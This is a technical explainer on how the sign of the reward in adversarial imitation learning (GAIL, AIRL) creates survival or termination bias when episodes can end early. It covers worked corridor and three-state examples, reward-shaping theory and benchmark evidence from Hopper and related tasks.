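# Reward bias in adversarial imitation learning and neutral reward functions

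## How does adversarial imitation learning get its reward?

Adversarial imitation learning trains an artificial agent, often a simulated robot, from recordings of an expert doing a task. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Ordinarily a programmer writes the formula for that reward. This is simple in chess, where a win can earn one point, but *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is tedious or impossible for many real tasks, while demonstrating the right behaviour is often easy. Adversarial imitation learning therefore computes the reward from the demonstrations. A classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward when the classifier rates its behaviour as more likely to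 be the expert's.

The method dates from 2016 and is still used. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation in which the learner sees the expert's states but not its actions, lists it as one of two ways to match the expert's pattern of state visits. The other is a family of methods known as DICE.

### Policies, episodes and returns

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Cell 5 holds a charging dock, and cell 1 is the top of an open staircase. The robot's state is the cell it is in. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained robot might go left or right with equal probability in every cell. An episode is one run, from cell 3 until the run stops.

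An episode can stop because the task has ended or because the experimenter has cut it off. Docking and falling down the stairs both end the task, so cells 1 and 5 are terminal states. A time limit of, say, 100 steps cuts the episode off while the robot is still in the corridor and could have carried on.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The reward at the second step is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number a little below one, the reward at the third step by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at each of three steps, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Steps after a terminal state add nothing to the return. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

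An expert in this corridor would go right twice and dock. In imitation learning, the robot must learn to do the same from a record of those moves, without anyone telling it that docking is good or stairs are bad.

### The GAIL loop

The founding algorithm comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and goes by the initials of that title, GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. The second network keeps its usual name, the discriminator. Write D(s,a) for its estimate of the probability that action a in state s came from the expert. Training then goes round a loop:

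1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights so that D moves towards 1 on the expert's pairs and towards 0 on the policy's.
3. Pass each of the policy's pairs through the updated discriminator and turn D into a reward with a fixed formula.
4. Take one reinforcement-learning step that raises the policy's expected return under those rewards. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in a single update.
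5. Start again with the new policy.

The third step has no counterpart in image generation, where the generator learns from gradients that flow back through the discriminator. GAIL gives the policy a reward instead, so someone has to choose the formula that turns D into that reward, and more than one formula works. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) calls this formula the reward assignment function and observes that researchers have put most of their effort into better discriminators and much less into this choice.

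The reward also changes during training because the discriminator keeps learning. The same action in the same state can receive a high reward in one round and a low reward fifty rounds later, once the policy has adopted the action and it no longer distinguishes the expert from the policy.

Behavioural cloning, the older alternative, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors take the agent into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes more errors. GAIL instead trains the agent on its own runs and rewards it for staying in states the expert visits.

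Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simple robot arm task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, traced most of the general advantage of adversarial methods to how they push the policy to visit the same states as the expert, while cloning only matches the expert's actions in the recorded states.

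*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL could learn most of the standard simulated-robot tasks from as few as 200 recorded expert steps, but could need up to 25 million steps of the agent's own practice.

### What an ideal discriminator measures

A policy's pattern of visits has a precise form, the occupancy measure. For a policy π, Ho and Ermon define it as

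ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all time steps t and adds up the discounted chances of being in s. In words, it is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less.

Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so copying the measure means copying the policy. The expected return of a policy is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of ρ_π(s,a) times the reward for that pair. A policy with the expert's occupancy measure therefore earns the expert's expected return under any reward that depends on states and actions, including the expert's own reward, even if it was never written down.

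In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the expert's measure is 1 for going right in cell 3 and 0.9 for going right in cell 4. The untrained robot wanders, so its values for those two pairs are 0.840 and 0.378, and it also has visits to cell 2 and moves to the left. The totals are 1.9 for the expert and 3.19 for the robot. To compare the two as proportions, we divide each value by its own total. (Chirra and colleagues multiply by 1 − γ instead, which has the same effect when episodes never end.) The expert's shares are then 0.526 and 0.474, and the robot's are 0.263 and 0.118. The expert's share is therefore twice the robot's for going right in cell 3 and four times the robot's for going right in cell 4.

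An ideal discriminator recovers exactly these ratios. Suppose it sees equal numbers of expert and policy pairs, and write ρ_E for the expert's share of visits to a pair and ρ_π for the policy's. Training with the usual classification loss picks, for each pair, the D that maximises

ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), and hence D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Now take the logit of D, defined as log D − log(1 − D), or equivalently log(D / (1 − D)). The common denominator cancels, and what remains is

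logit = log(ρ_E / ρ_π).

So the logit of an ideal discriminator is the log of the ratio between how often the expert visits a state-action pair and how often the policy does. For the robot's step right in cell 3, D is 2/3 and the logit is log 2, about 0.69. In cell 4, D is 4/5 and the logit is log 4, about 1.39. When the policy matches the expert, every ratio is one, so D is 0.5 and the logit is zero everywhere.

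Real discriminators only approximate this. The expert never moves left, so the ideal D for a step left is 0 and the ideal logit is minus infinity, but a trained network returns a finite negative number that depends on its regularisation and how long it has trained. The demonstrations are also a finite sample. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment most state-action pairs will not appear in the expert's record, including pairs the expert would visit given more time. A low D can therefore mean either that the expert avoids a pair or that the demonstrations don't include it.

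### Three ways to turn D into a reward

The positive reward, used in the original GAIL, is −log(1 − D), which is never below zero. Its sign comes from Ho and Ermon's derivation, which uses costs (negated rewards) and allows only cost functions that are negative everywhere.

The negative reward is log D, which is never above zero. Kostrikov and colleagues described it in 2018 as a common variant, often chosen for tasks with a per-step penalty. But in 2021, Orsini and colleagues called it a natural choice that they had not seen in the literature.

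The neutral reward is the logit itself, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign and is zero at D = 0.5. It goes back to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, the method that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put forward. Their purpose had nothing to do with the sign. They wanted to recover a reward that would still work after the environment changed, for instance when a wall in a maze moved or a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. To that end they gave the discriminator a special form,

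D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function. Put this into log D − log(1 − D) and the denominators cancel again, leaving f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Added up over an episode, the first term is a learned reward and the second is a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied, which together make up the objective of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the theory Fu and colleagues started from. Chirra and colleagues, among others, have since used the same formula with an ordinary discriminator, where it is simply the logit.

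| D | Expert's visits relative to the policy's, if D is ideal | Positive: −log(1 − D) | Negative: log D | Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

The table uses natural logarithms. In every row, the neutral reward is the sum of the other two, apart from rounding, which is why Wang and Li (2021) call it the combination reward in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*.

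All three columns rise with D, but they differ in where they rise fastest. From D = 0.1 to D = 0.5, the positive reward gains 0.588 and the negative reward gains 1.609. From 0.5 to 0.9, these gains are reversed. The positive reward therefore separates good imitation from very good imitation but changes little among poor attempts, while the negative reward does the opposite. The neutral reward gains 2.197 over each range.

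### A warning about notation

From here on, D means the probability that a pair came from the expert. Papers differ on this, and swapping the labels turns one reward into another. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, and the policy minimises the cost log D. In this report's notation that cost is log(1 − D), so the reward is −log(1 − D), the positive form. A reader who sees "log D" in their paper and assumes this report's convention will wrongly conclude that GAIL has a negative reward.

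*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) restates Ho and Ermon's objective with the expert and policy labels swapped. In Kostrikov and colleagues' training objective, D is the probability that a pair came from the policy, but in their reward formulas it is the probability that the pair came from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues treat expert pairs as the positive class and give GAIL's reward as log D, while Chirra and colleagues give a formula equal to −log(1 − D), so the same algorithm's reward is negative in the first paper and positive in the second.

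The base of the logarithm is a smaller source of confusion. A worked example in the paper by Kostrikov and colleagues gives the positive reward at D = 0.5 as about 0.3, which is the base-10 value; the natural logarithm gives 0.693. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same constant and does not change their signs.

### Why the choice could look harmless

In the corridor, all three formulas give the expert's step right a higher reward than a step left. In an early comparison on four standard tasks, Fu and colleagues gave AIRL and GAIL 50 demonstrations each and judged the difference in performance negligible. AIRL scored 1,839.8 to GAIL's 1,642.8 on a running two-legged "half-cheetah", and 1,238.6 to GAIL's 1,358.7 on a four-legged "ant". The two methods differ in their discriminators as well as their rewards, so this was not a clean test of the reward formula, but it gave little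 reason to worry about which formula was used.

A theoretical argument also supports treating the three rewards as interchangeable. A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions agree and positive when they do not. With an ideal discriminator, training on the neutral reward minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's, and training on the positive reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. The negative reward corresponds to a third divergence, which Chirra and colleagues list as unnamed. All three reach zero when the policy visits everything exactly as often as the expert does.

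Orsini and colleagues note that this result requires every episode to have the same length. But a corridor episode can last two steps or a hundred, depending on what the robot does, so the sign of the reward affects how long the robot should keep going to maximize its total reward.

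## Why does the sign of the reward change what the agent does?

When an agent can end an episode early, standard implementations give it zero reward for every step after it does. Regardless of what the demonstrations show, the agent then gains by prolonging the episode if every step's reward is positive, and by ending it sooner if every step's reward is negative.

### The zero after the end

The zero is a by-product of how reinforcement-learning code computes returns. Most algorithms train an extra network to estimate the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. To update the estimate for one state, the code adds the reward just received to γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the next state is terminal, the code multiplies that second term by zero. The update for the robot's last step in the corridor therefore uses only the reward for that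 step, whether the robot docked or fell down the stairs.

Kostrikov and colleagues describe the same convention with an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters after an episode ends and never leaves. By convention, the agent's reward at every step there is zero. They observe that many imitation-learning algorithms adopt this convention without stating it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the zero does no harm, because whoever writes the reward can take it into account and choose the sign that suits the task. A programmer can give a robot a reward of 1 per step to make it stay upright, or −1 per step to make it hurry. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the aim is to make the episode as long as possible when every step earns the same positive reward, and as short as possible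 when every step earns the same negative reward.

In adversarial imitation learning, the sign of the reward depends on whether the researcher chose −log(1 − D) or log D, a choice they may have made for unrelated reasons. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) write in *DERAIL*, a suite of small diagnostic tasks for imitation learning, that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. The agent then prolongs episodes or cuts them short, depending on the sign of the learned reward.

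### Adding a constant to every step

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the agent earns r_0 at the first step, r_1 at the second, and so on up to r_{T−1}. Now add the same constant c to every one of these rewards. The return grows by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side depends only on the episode length T. If every episode lasts 100 steps, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the agent can influence T, a positive c rewards longer episodes and a negative c rewards shorter ones.

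In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the constant adds 1.9 to the return of a robot that docks after two steps. It adds 10.0 to the return of a robot that paces between cells 3 and 4 until the 100-step limit. Pacing is therefore better with the constant, unless docking was better by more than 8.1 without it.

The same reasoning applies to the three reward formulas, although they do not differ by an exact constant. The positive reward minus the negative reward is −log(1 − D) − log D, which has a minimum of 1.386 at D = 0.5. Replacing the negative reward with the positive one therefore adds at least 1.386 to the reward at every step. When the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, the two formulas differ by exactly that constant.

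### Paying the agent after the end

A second identity covers the case where the reward after the end is not zero. Call the reward in the absorbing state r_a. The agent collects it at every step from T onwards, so its full return is

Σ_{t<T} γ^t r_t + Σ_{t≥T} γ^t r_a.

If the agent earned r_a at every step from the very beginning, its return would be r_a/(1 − γ). The actual return differs from that only in the first T steps, where the agent earns r_t instead of r_a. So the full return is also

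r_a/(1 − γ) + Σ_{t<T} γ^t (r_t − r_a).

The first term is the same for every policy, so the agent can only change the second, which compares each step's reward with r_a, the absorbing state's reward. A step by itself adds to the return if its reward is greater than r_a. In ordinary code r_a is zero, so this depends only on the sign of r_t.

The identity also shows how large a hidden reward the zero can amount to. At D = 0.5, the negative reward is −0.693 per step, with zero after the episode ends. Adding 0.693 to both leaves every difference r_t − r_a unchanged, so the agent's preferences stay the same. The agent now gets zero during the episode and 0.693 per step forever afterwards. With γ = 0.99, that stream has a discounted value of 69.3 when it starts. An agent trained on the negative reward therefore behaves as if every exit, including the one down the stairs, led to a reward of 69.3.

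Adding a constant to the reward is therefore harmless even when episodes vary in length, provided it is added to r_a as well as to every r_t. Kostrikov and colleagues address the bias by learning r_a from the demonstrations instead of leaving it at zero.

### What reward shaping had already established

Much of this was known well before GAIL. Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to a task to help an agent learn faster, for example by paying it a little for each step towards a distant goal. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the safe addition is

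F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the rewards can lead to a worse policy in some environment.

F is safe because its terms cancel from one step to the next. Each step adds an amount for arriving in a state, and the next step subtracts that amount for leaving it. Over T steps the discounted sum is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). In an endless episode the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s_0), which depends on where the agent started. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates this argument and adds that individual steps around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total return by going round the loop.

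Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant bonus c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), since γΦ − Φ then equals c. Substituting this potential into the sum above gives c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is the first identity again.

When episodes can end early, however, terminal states must have a potential of zero, because there is no next step to subtract the potential that the last one added. For c to leave the optimal policy unchanged, the step into a terminal state must therefore add 0 − c/(γ − 1), or c/(1 − γ), to the reward. This is c for the step itself plus a discounted c for every step the agent would have spent in the absorbing state. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the total is 100, whereas ordinary code adds only 1.

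Müller and Kudenko note that an earlier paper on constant reward shifts, by Sun and colleagues, omitted this condition, so the shift could change the optimal policy in tasks with terminal states. They also warn that meeting the condition in their own method can put large rewards on the last step, which can draw early exploration towards any terminal state, good or bad, or drive it away from all of them. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the condition by leaving non-zero potentials on terminal states, giving up the guarantee of an unchanged policy to try to speed up learning.

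As Bahrpeyma stresses, the 1999 theorem's guarantee applies when a term is added to the original task reward, whereas GAIL replaces that reward altogether. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a reward learned by GAIL is a good one. It still identifies which changes to a given reward leave the optimal policy unchanged, and adding a constant that stops at the end of the episode is not one of them.

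### Survival bias and termination bias

Survival bias is an incentive to prolong the episode, and termination bias is an incentive to end it early. Neither incentive comes from the demonstrations. The positive reward, −log(1 − D), creates survival bias because it is above zero for any D above zero. The negative reward, log D, creates termination bias because it is below zero for any D below one. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use these names and trace both biases to the implicit reward of zero after the episode ends, as do Wang and Li.

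Whether a bias hurts depends on the task. In a survival task, an episode ends early when the agent fails. For example, an episode of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ends when the robot gets into a bad pose, so an agent that earns more reward from longer episodes has an incentive to stay on its foot whatever the expert did. In a goal task, the agent should finish quickly, and the same incentive keeps it from finishing. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, the agent can then stall by moving in loops or, where actions are continuous quantities such as forces, by making movements so small that it stays close to states the expert visited and keeps collecting reward there.

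Termination bias, by contrast, can help in a goal task where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, but many tasks can end in other ways. Jena and colleagues give the example of a robot that should pick up a glass but breaks it. The task is now impossible and the episode ends, so the agent stops receiving negative rewards.

### A loop that earns more than the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues show survival bias in an environment with three states. The agent starts in state 1, from which it can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, which takes two steps. A rival policy returns to state 1 once before going to the goal, so it takes four steps.

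They give the ideal discriminator's output as 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2 and 2/3 for the move to the goal. Both values follow from counting visits. Half of the expert's moves are from 1 to 2 and half are to the goal. Of the looping policy's four moves, two are from 1 to 2, one goes back and one is to the goal. With D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), the move from 1 to 2 gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2, and the move to the goal gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The move back gets 0 because the expert never makes it. Discounting the visits with γ = 0.99 changes only the value for the move to the goal, to 0.669.

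Under the positive reward, the move from 1 to 2 then earns −log(1/2) = 0.693, the move to the goal earns −log(1/3) = 1.099, and the move back earns nothing. (The paper's 0.3 and 0.477 are the first two values in base 10.) With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.9801 × 0.693 + 0.9703 × 1.099 = 2.44

The loop earns a much higher return, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the move back as something the expert never does. Because the reward is never negative, the agent gets at worst zero for that move, and the detour then lets it collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time. Delaying the final reward by two steps reduces its value by only about 2%.

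The expert's path earns more only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 is smaller than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 0.0201, so the last move would have to earn about 50 times as much as the first. Here it earns 1.6 times as much. A lower discount factor reduces the value of later rewards, and with these rewards the expert's path earns more once γ is below about 0.73. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that GAIL can converge to the expert's policy with the positive reward only for certain values of γ, which depend heavily on the task.

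### Can the discriminator correct the loop?

In this environment, the discriminator can do very little to make the loop unattractive, even though it keeps learning.

Suppose the policy loops k times before it goes to the goal. For any k, exactly half of its moves are from 1 to 2, just like the expert's, so D for that move stays at 1/2 and its reward stays at 0.693. Only the reward for reaching the goal grows with k, because that move becomes a smaller share of the policy's moves. With plain visit counts, D for the final move is (k + 1)/(k + 2), and the positive reward is log(k + 2). This reward must exceed 50 times 0.693, or about 34.5, for finishing to beat another loop. After 499 loops, which fill an episode of 1,000 steps, it is 6.2.

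Implementations also cap the reward. Jena and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, which replaces 1 − D with a small number ε whenever 1 − D falls below ε, so that the reward can't exceed log(1/ε). With ε = 10⁻⁸, the cap is 18.4, and no discriminator could make finishing the better choice.

It does not help to start from a policy that already copies the expert perfectly. D is then 1/2 for both of the expert's moves. The expert's path earns 1.38 and the path with one loop earns 2.05, so the next round of reinforcement learning pushes the policy away from the expert's behaviour.

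### The threshold under a perfect discriminator

Jena and colleagues make a more general version of the argument. They assume an "oracle discriminator" that recognises the expert's action in every state without error. The agent earns a fixed positive reward R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. The expert needs p steps to finish, so its return is

R(1 − γ^p)/(1 − γ).

The rival policy copies the expert for p − 1 steps and stops just short of the end. From there it alternates for ever between a wrong action, which earns 0, and an expert action that puts it back where it was, which earns R. Its return is

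R(1 − γ^(p−1))/(1 − γ) + Rγ^p/(1 − γ²).

The two policies earn the same for the first p − 1 steps. After that, the expert gets one more reward, worth Rγ^(p−1), and the looping policy gets the endless tail, worth Rγ^p/(1 − γ²). The tail is at least as large when

γ ≥ 1 − γ²,

which holds for every γ from 0.618 upwards. Neither R nor p appears in the condition, so a larger reward or a shorter task would not change the threshold. Researchers typically set γ close to 1. At 0.99, the tail is worth about 50 times as much as the step that completes the task.

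The threshold does not depend on the loop being endless, which matters because real episodes have time limits. A single detour before finishing earns 0, then γR, then γ²R, compared with R for finishing at once. The detour returns at least as much as finishing at once when γ + γ² is at least 1, which is the same condition as for the endless loop. A time limit caps the gain from looping but does not remove it.

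The argument requires that the agent can return to where it was after a wrong action. For example, a robot in a corridor can step left and then right again, and a robot arm can move away from a block and return to it. If every mistake is irreversible, the agent has no loop to exploit, although it may still find slower routes to the goal.

The discriminator in this calculation makes no errors, so survival bias comes from the formula that turns a correct classification into a reward. More demonstrations or a better classifier would not remove it.

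### The same loop under the other two rewards

Under the negative and neutral rewards, an ideal D of 0 for the move back in the three-state example would give any path containing that move a return of negative infinity, so the tables below use 0.01 instead.

| Move | D | Positive reward | Negative reward | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.605 | −4.595 |
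| 2 to the goal | 2/3 | 1.099 | −0.405 | 0.693 |

With γ = 0.99, the two paths earn:

| Path | Positive reward | Negative reward | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, two steps | 1.78 | −1.09 | 0.69 |
| One loop, four steps | 2.45 | −6.33 | −3.88 |

Both of the other rewards give the expert the highest return, but for different reasons. The negative reward would do so whatever the discriminator had learned about the move back. Even if D for that move were 1, meaning certainty that the expert made it, the loop would earn −1.77, which is less than the expert's −1.09. The loop is longer, and the reward for each step is negative or at best zero.

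Under the neutral reward, the outcome depends on the discriminator. The move from 1 to 2 earns zero because both policies make it equally often, so repeating it adds nothing to the return. Looping has the lower return because the move back has a low D, and it would have the higher return if D for that move were above about 0.503. Jena and colleagues prove for their oracle discriminator that looping is never advantageous under the neutral reward, whatever the value of γ.

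### Failing as the quickest way out

The three-state example makes the negative reward look good because its only exit is the goal. A second exit changes that. Stretch the corridor so that the dock is several steps to the robot's right, and put the stairs one step to its left. Suppose the policy has learned to walk right as the expert does, so that D is 0.5 for each of those steps, and that D for stepping onto the stairs is 0.01. (No paper reports this example, and the figures that follow are simple arithmetic without discounting.)

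The robot receives a reward of −0.693 for each step towards the dock and a single reward of −4.605 for falling down the stairs. If the dock is six steps away, walking there gives a total of −4.16 and is the better choice. If it is seven steps away, walking gives −4.85, so the robot does better by falling down the stairs. Discounting with γ = 0.99 raises the total for the seven-step walk to −4.71, which is still worse than falling.

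The discriminator is also correct in this example. It gives the fall a probability of 1%, so the reward for falling is very low. But the agent receives that penalty only once, while it receives a smaller penalty at every step of correct behaviour. Since the penalty per step is 0.693, or log 2, walking n steps gives the same total reward as one action with D = 1/2^n. If the discriminator gives the fall a probability of one in a thousand, falling is worse than walking only if the dock is fewer than ten steps away. At one in a million, the dock must be fewer than twenty steps away, and simulated-robot episodes can run to hundreds of steps.

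The other two rewards keep the robot off the stairs here. Under the positive reward, the robot gets 0.01 for the fall and 0.693 for each step to the right, so it stays in the corridor, although it may never dock. Under the neutral reward, the fall carries a penalty of 4.6, while the walk carries no penalty however long it is, as long as D for the steps to the right stays at or above 0.5.

### Opposite biases in working code

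Freire and colleagues turned the three-state example into a test for existing software. Their environment also has two states that the agent can alternate between and a terminal state it can reach from the second, and episodes last at most ten steps. In the EarlyTerm+ version, every step earns a true reward of 1, so the best policy alternates for all ten steps. In the EarlyTerm− version, every step earns −1, so the best policy leaves as soon as it can. The imitation-learning algorithms are not given these rewards, only demonstrations from an expert that follows the best policy in each version.

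The experiment covered three open-source implementations of GAIL, each trained 15 times with different random seeds. Two of them, from the libraries imitation and Stable Baselines, matched the expert when the expert stayed. When the expert left, they scored worse than an agent acting at random, because they prolonged the episode even though every demonstration showed the expert leaving. The third, from the code that Fu released for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, matched the expert that left but scored worse than random when the expert stayed.

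All three programs are called GAIL and were given the same demonstrations. Freire and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the sign of the reward, because the first two implementations have a positive bias and the third has a negative one. The experiment used a tiny environment and mostly default settings, so it can't show how strong the bias is in a realistic task. It does show that a failure previously predicted only in theory also occurs in code that other researchers use.

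Testing on only one version would have been misleading. On EarlyTerm+ the first two implementations look like perfect imitators and the third looks broken, while on EarlyTerm− the reverse is true. According to the documentation of the imitation library, evaluating imitation learning in any environment where episodes vary in length can be "deeply misleading". Someone has to design the conditions that end an episode by hand, usually to mark success or failure, so those conditions carry information about the reward.

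## How much of a good imitation score can the bias alone produce?

Survival bias alone can produce about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Kostrikov and colleagues found this in 2018 by training an agent on a reward that did not depend on the demonstrations.

### The constant-reward control

In one test, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair and is never trained. Under the positive reward, the agent then earns −log(1 − 0.5), or about 0.693, at every step, whatever it does. The reinforcement learning runs as usual, but without using the demonstrations.

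The return then depends only on how long the episode lasts, so the agent can only learn to prolong the episode. Any other positive constant would have the same effect.

The resulting policy scored about 1,000 per episode on Hopper under the environment's own reward, which the agent never received in training. It also outscored behavioural cloning, which did use the demonstrations.

A score of 1,000 in Hopper is about what a robot would earn by standing still for a full episode. *PROF* (2025), a paper on having language models write reward functions, describes the reward as mainly for forward movement, with a small bonus for a healthy posture. In the standard version, the bonus is 1 per step and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. An agent that made some progress and then fell could also score about 1,000, so the score alone doesn't show which happened.

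The comparison with cloning is less striking than it sounds because Kostrikov and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon before them, kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full recordings. In a later benchmark from *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), cloning scored 2,243 on a modified Hopper, compared with the expert's 2,631.

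### What this means for published scores

A Hopper score of 1,000 is not evidence of imitation, because a constant reward can produce it. The baseline for a new method that scores 1,500 is therefore 1,000, not the near-zero score of a random policy.

GAIL can reach the expert's score on Hopper, which takes fast forward movement, and a constant reward doesn't favour movement over standing still. So we can't assume that a third of every published Hopper score comes from the bias. We also can't subtract 1,000 and credit the rest to the demonstrations, because the bias may make it easier to learn from the discriminator. A robot that stays upright for longer gets more practice in states the expert visits. Kostrikov and colleagues seem right to draw the narrower conclusion that reinforcement learning can often solve this kind of task as long as the reward is positive, so we can infer little about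 the quality of the learned reward from a good score.

Evidence beyond Hopper comes from Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls over or, in one case, if a robot hand drops a pen, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. When the reward after the end was zero, the positive reward did much better on these five tasks than the other formulas. The researchers infer that much of the learning came from the bias more than from imitation. This evidence is less direct than the Hopper control because they compared reward formulas without removing the demonstrations, but it covers more robots and many more training settings.

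A constant reward does not always work, even where it should in theory. An agent can have a strong incentive to prolong an episode and still not learn how. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Amanda Dsouza (2022) tried several constants and could not reproduce the effect in her experiments, most of which used images as input. She suggests that the images, too little tuning or the discount factor may explain the failure.

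### How termination rules leak information about the task

Under the constant reward, the Hopper agent earns more only by making the episode last longer. The environment's designers chose to end an episode when the robot's height drops below 0.7 or any other state value leaves the range from −100 to 100, so an agent that avoids this ending has learned to stay on its foot. The prompts in *PROF* include the same rule in the task description for the language model, because it is useful for writing a Hopper reward.

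In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps, so any constant positive reward teaches balancing. According to an answer on AI Stack Exchange, an imitation algorithm can succeed here by rewarding every action, whether or not the expert would have taken it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a constant negative reward is enough. According to the imitation library's documentation, learning the reward for either task amounts to learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

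| Task | What ends an episode early | What a constant positive reward favours | What a constant negative reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | The pole falls | Balancing | Dropping the pole |
| MountainCar | The car reaches the top | Staying off the top | Reaching the top quickly |
| Hopper | The robot falls | Staying upright | Falling |
| Grid with lava | The agent reaches the goal or the lava | Avoiding both | The nearest exit, even if it is lava |

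In each of the first three tasks, one of the two reward signs gives the right behaviour. Neither sign does in the last task, where Dsouza's agent, trained without expert data, failed.

Methods that learn a reward from human preferences have the same problem. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the software fits a reward that agrees with the person's choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that adding a constant to the learned reward leaves the fit unchanged but can determine whether the agent should end an episode.

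Freire and colleagues saw this happen in their two EarlyTerm tasks, where the agent either alternates between two states or leaves. Every step in a task has the same true reward, so clips of equal length always tie and comparing them gives no information. Each run therefore kept its random initial reward. Some runs matched the expert because that reward happened to have the right sign, and others did no better than chance.

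Correcting the bias does not stop episode endings from leaking information about the task. Kostrikov and colleagues correct it by learning a reward for the absorbing state, so that the sign of the reward formula no longer determines whether ending an episode is good or bad. But if the expert never falls, its demonstrations never contain an absorbing state, and the discriminator can quickly learn that ending an episode is a mistake. That inference from the demonstrations is legitimate, but it depends on someone having written a rule that ends the episode after a fall. According to the imitation library's documentation, the correction only puts all algorithms in an equal position to exploit the leak.

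### Removing early endings

A fixed-horizon environment removes the leak by making every episode last the same number of steps. A Hopper robot that falls at step 50 then lies on the ground until step 1,000 and keeps receiving rewards. Because the agent can't change the episode's length, the sign of the reward no longer matters. Early endings have to be removed during training, not just for the final test, because otherwise the agent would keep whatever it had already learned from them.

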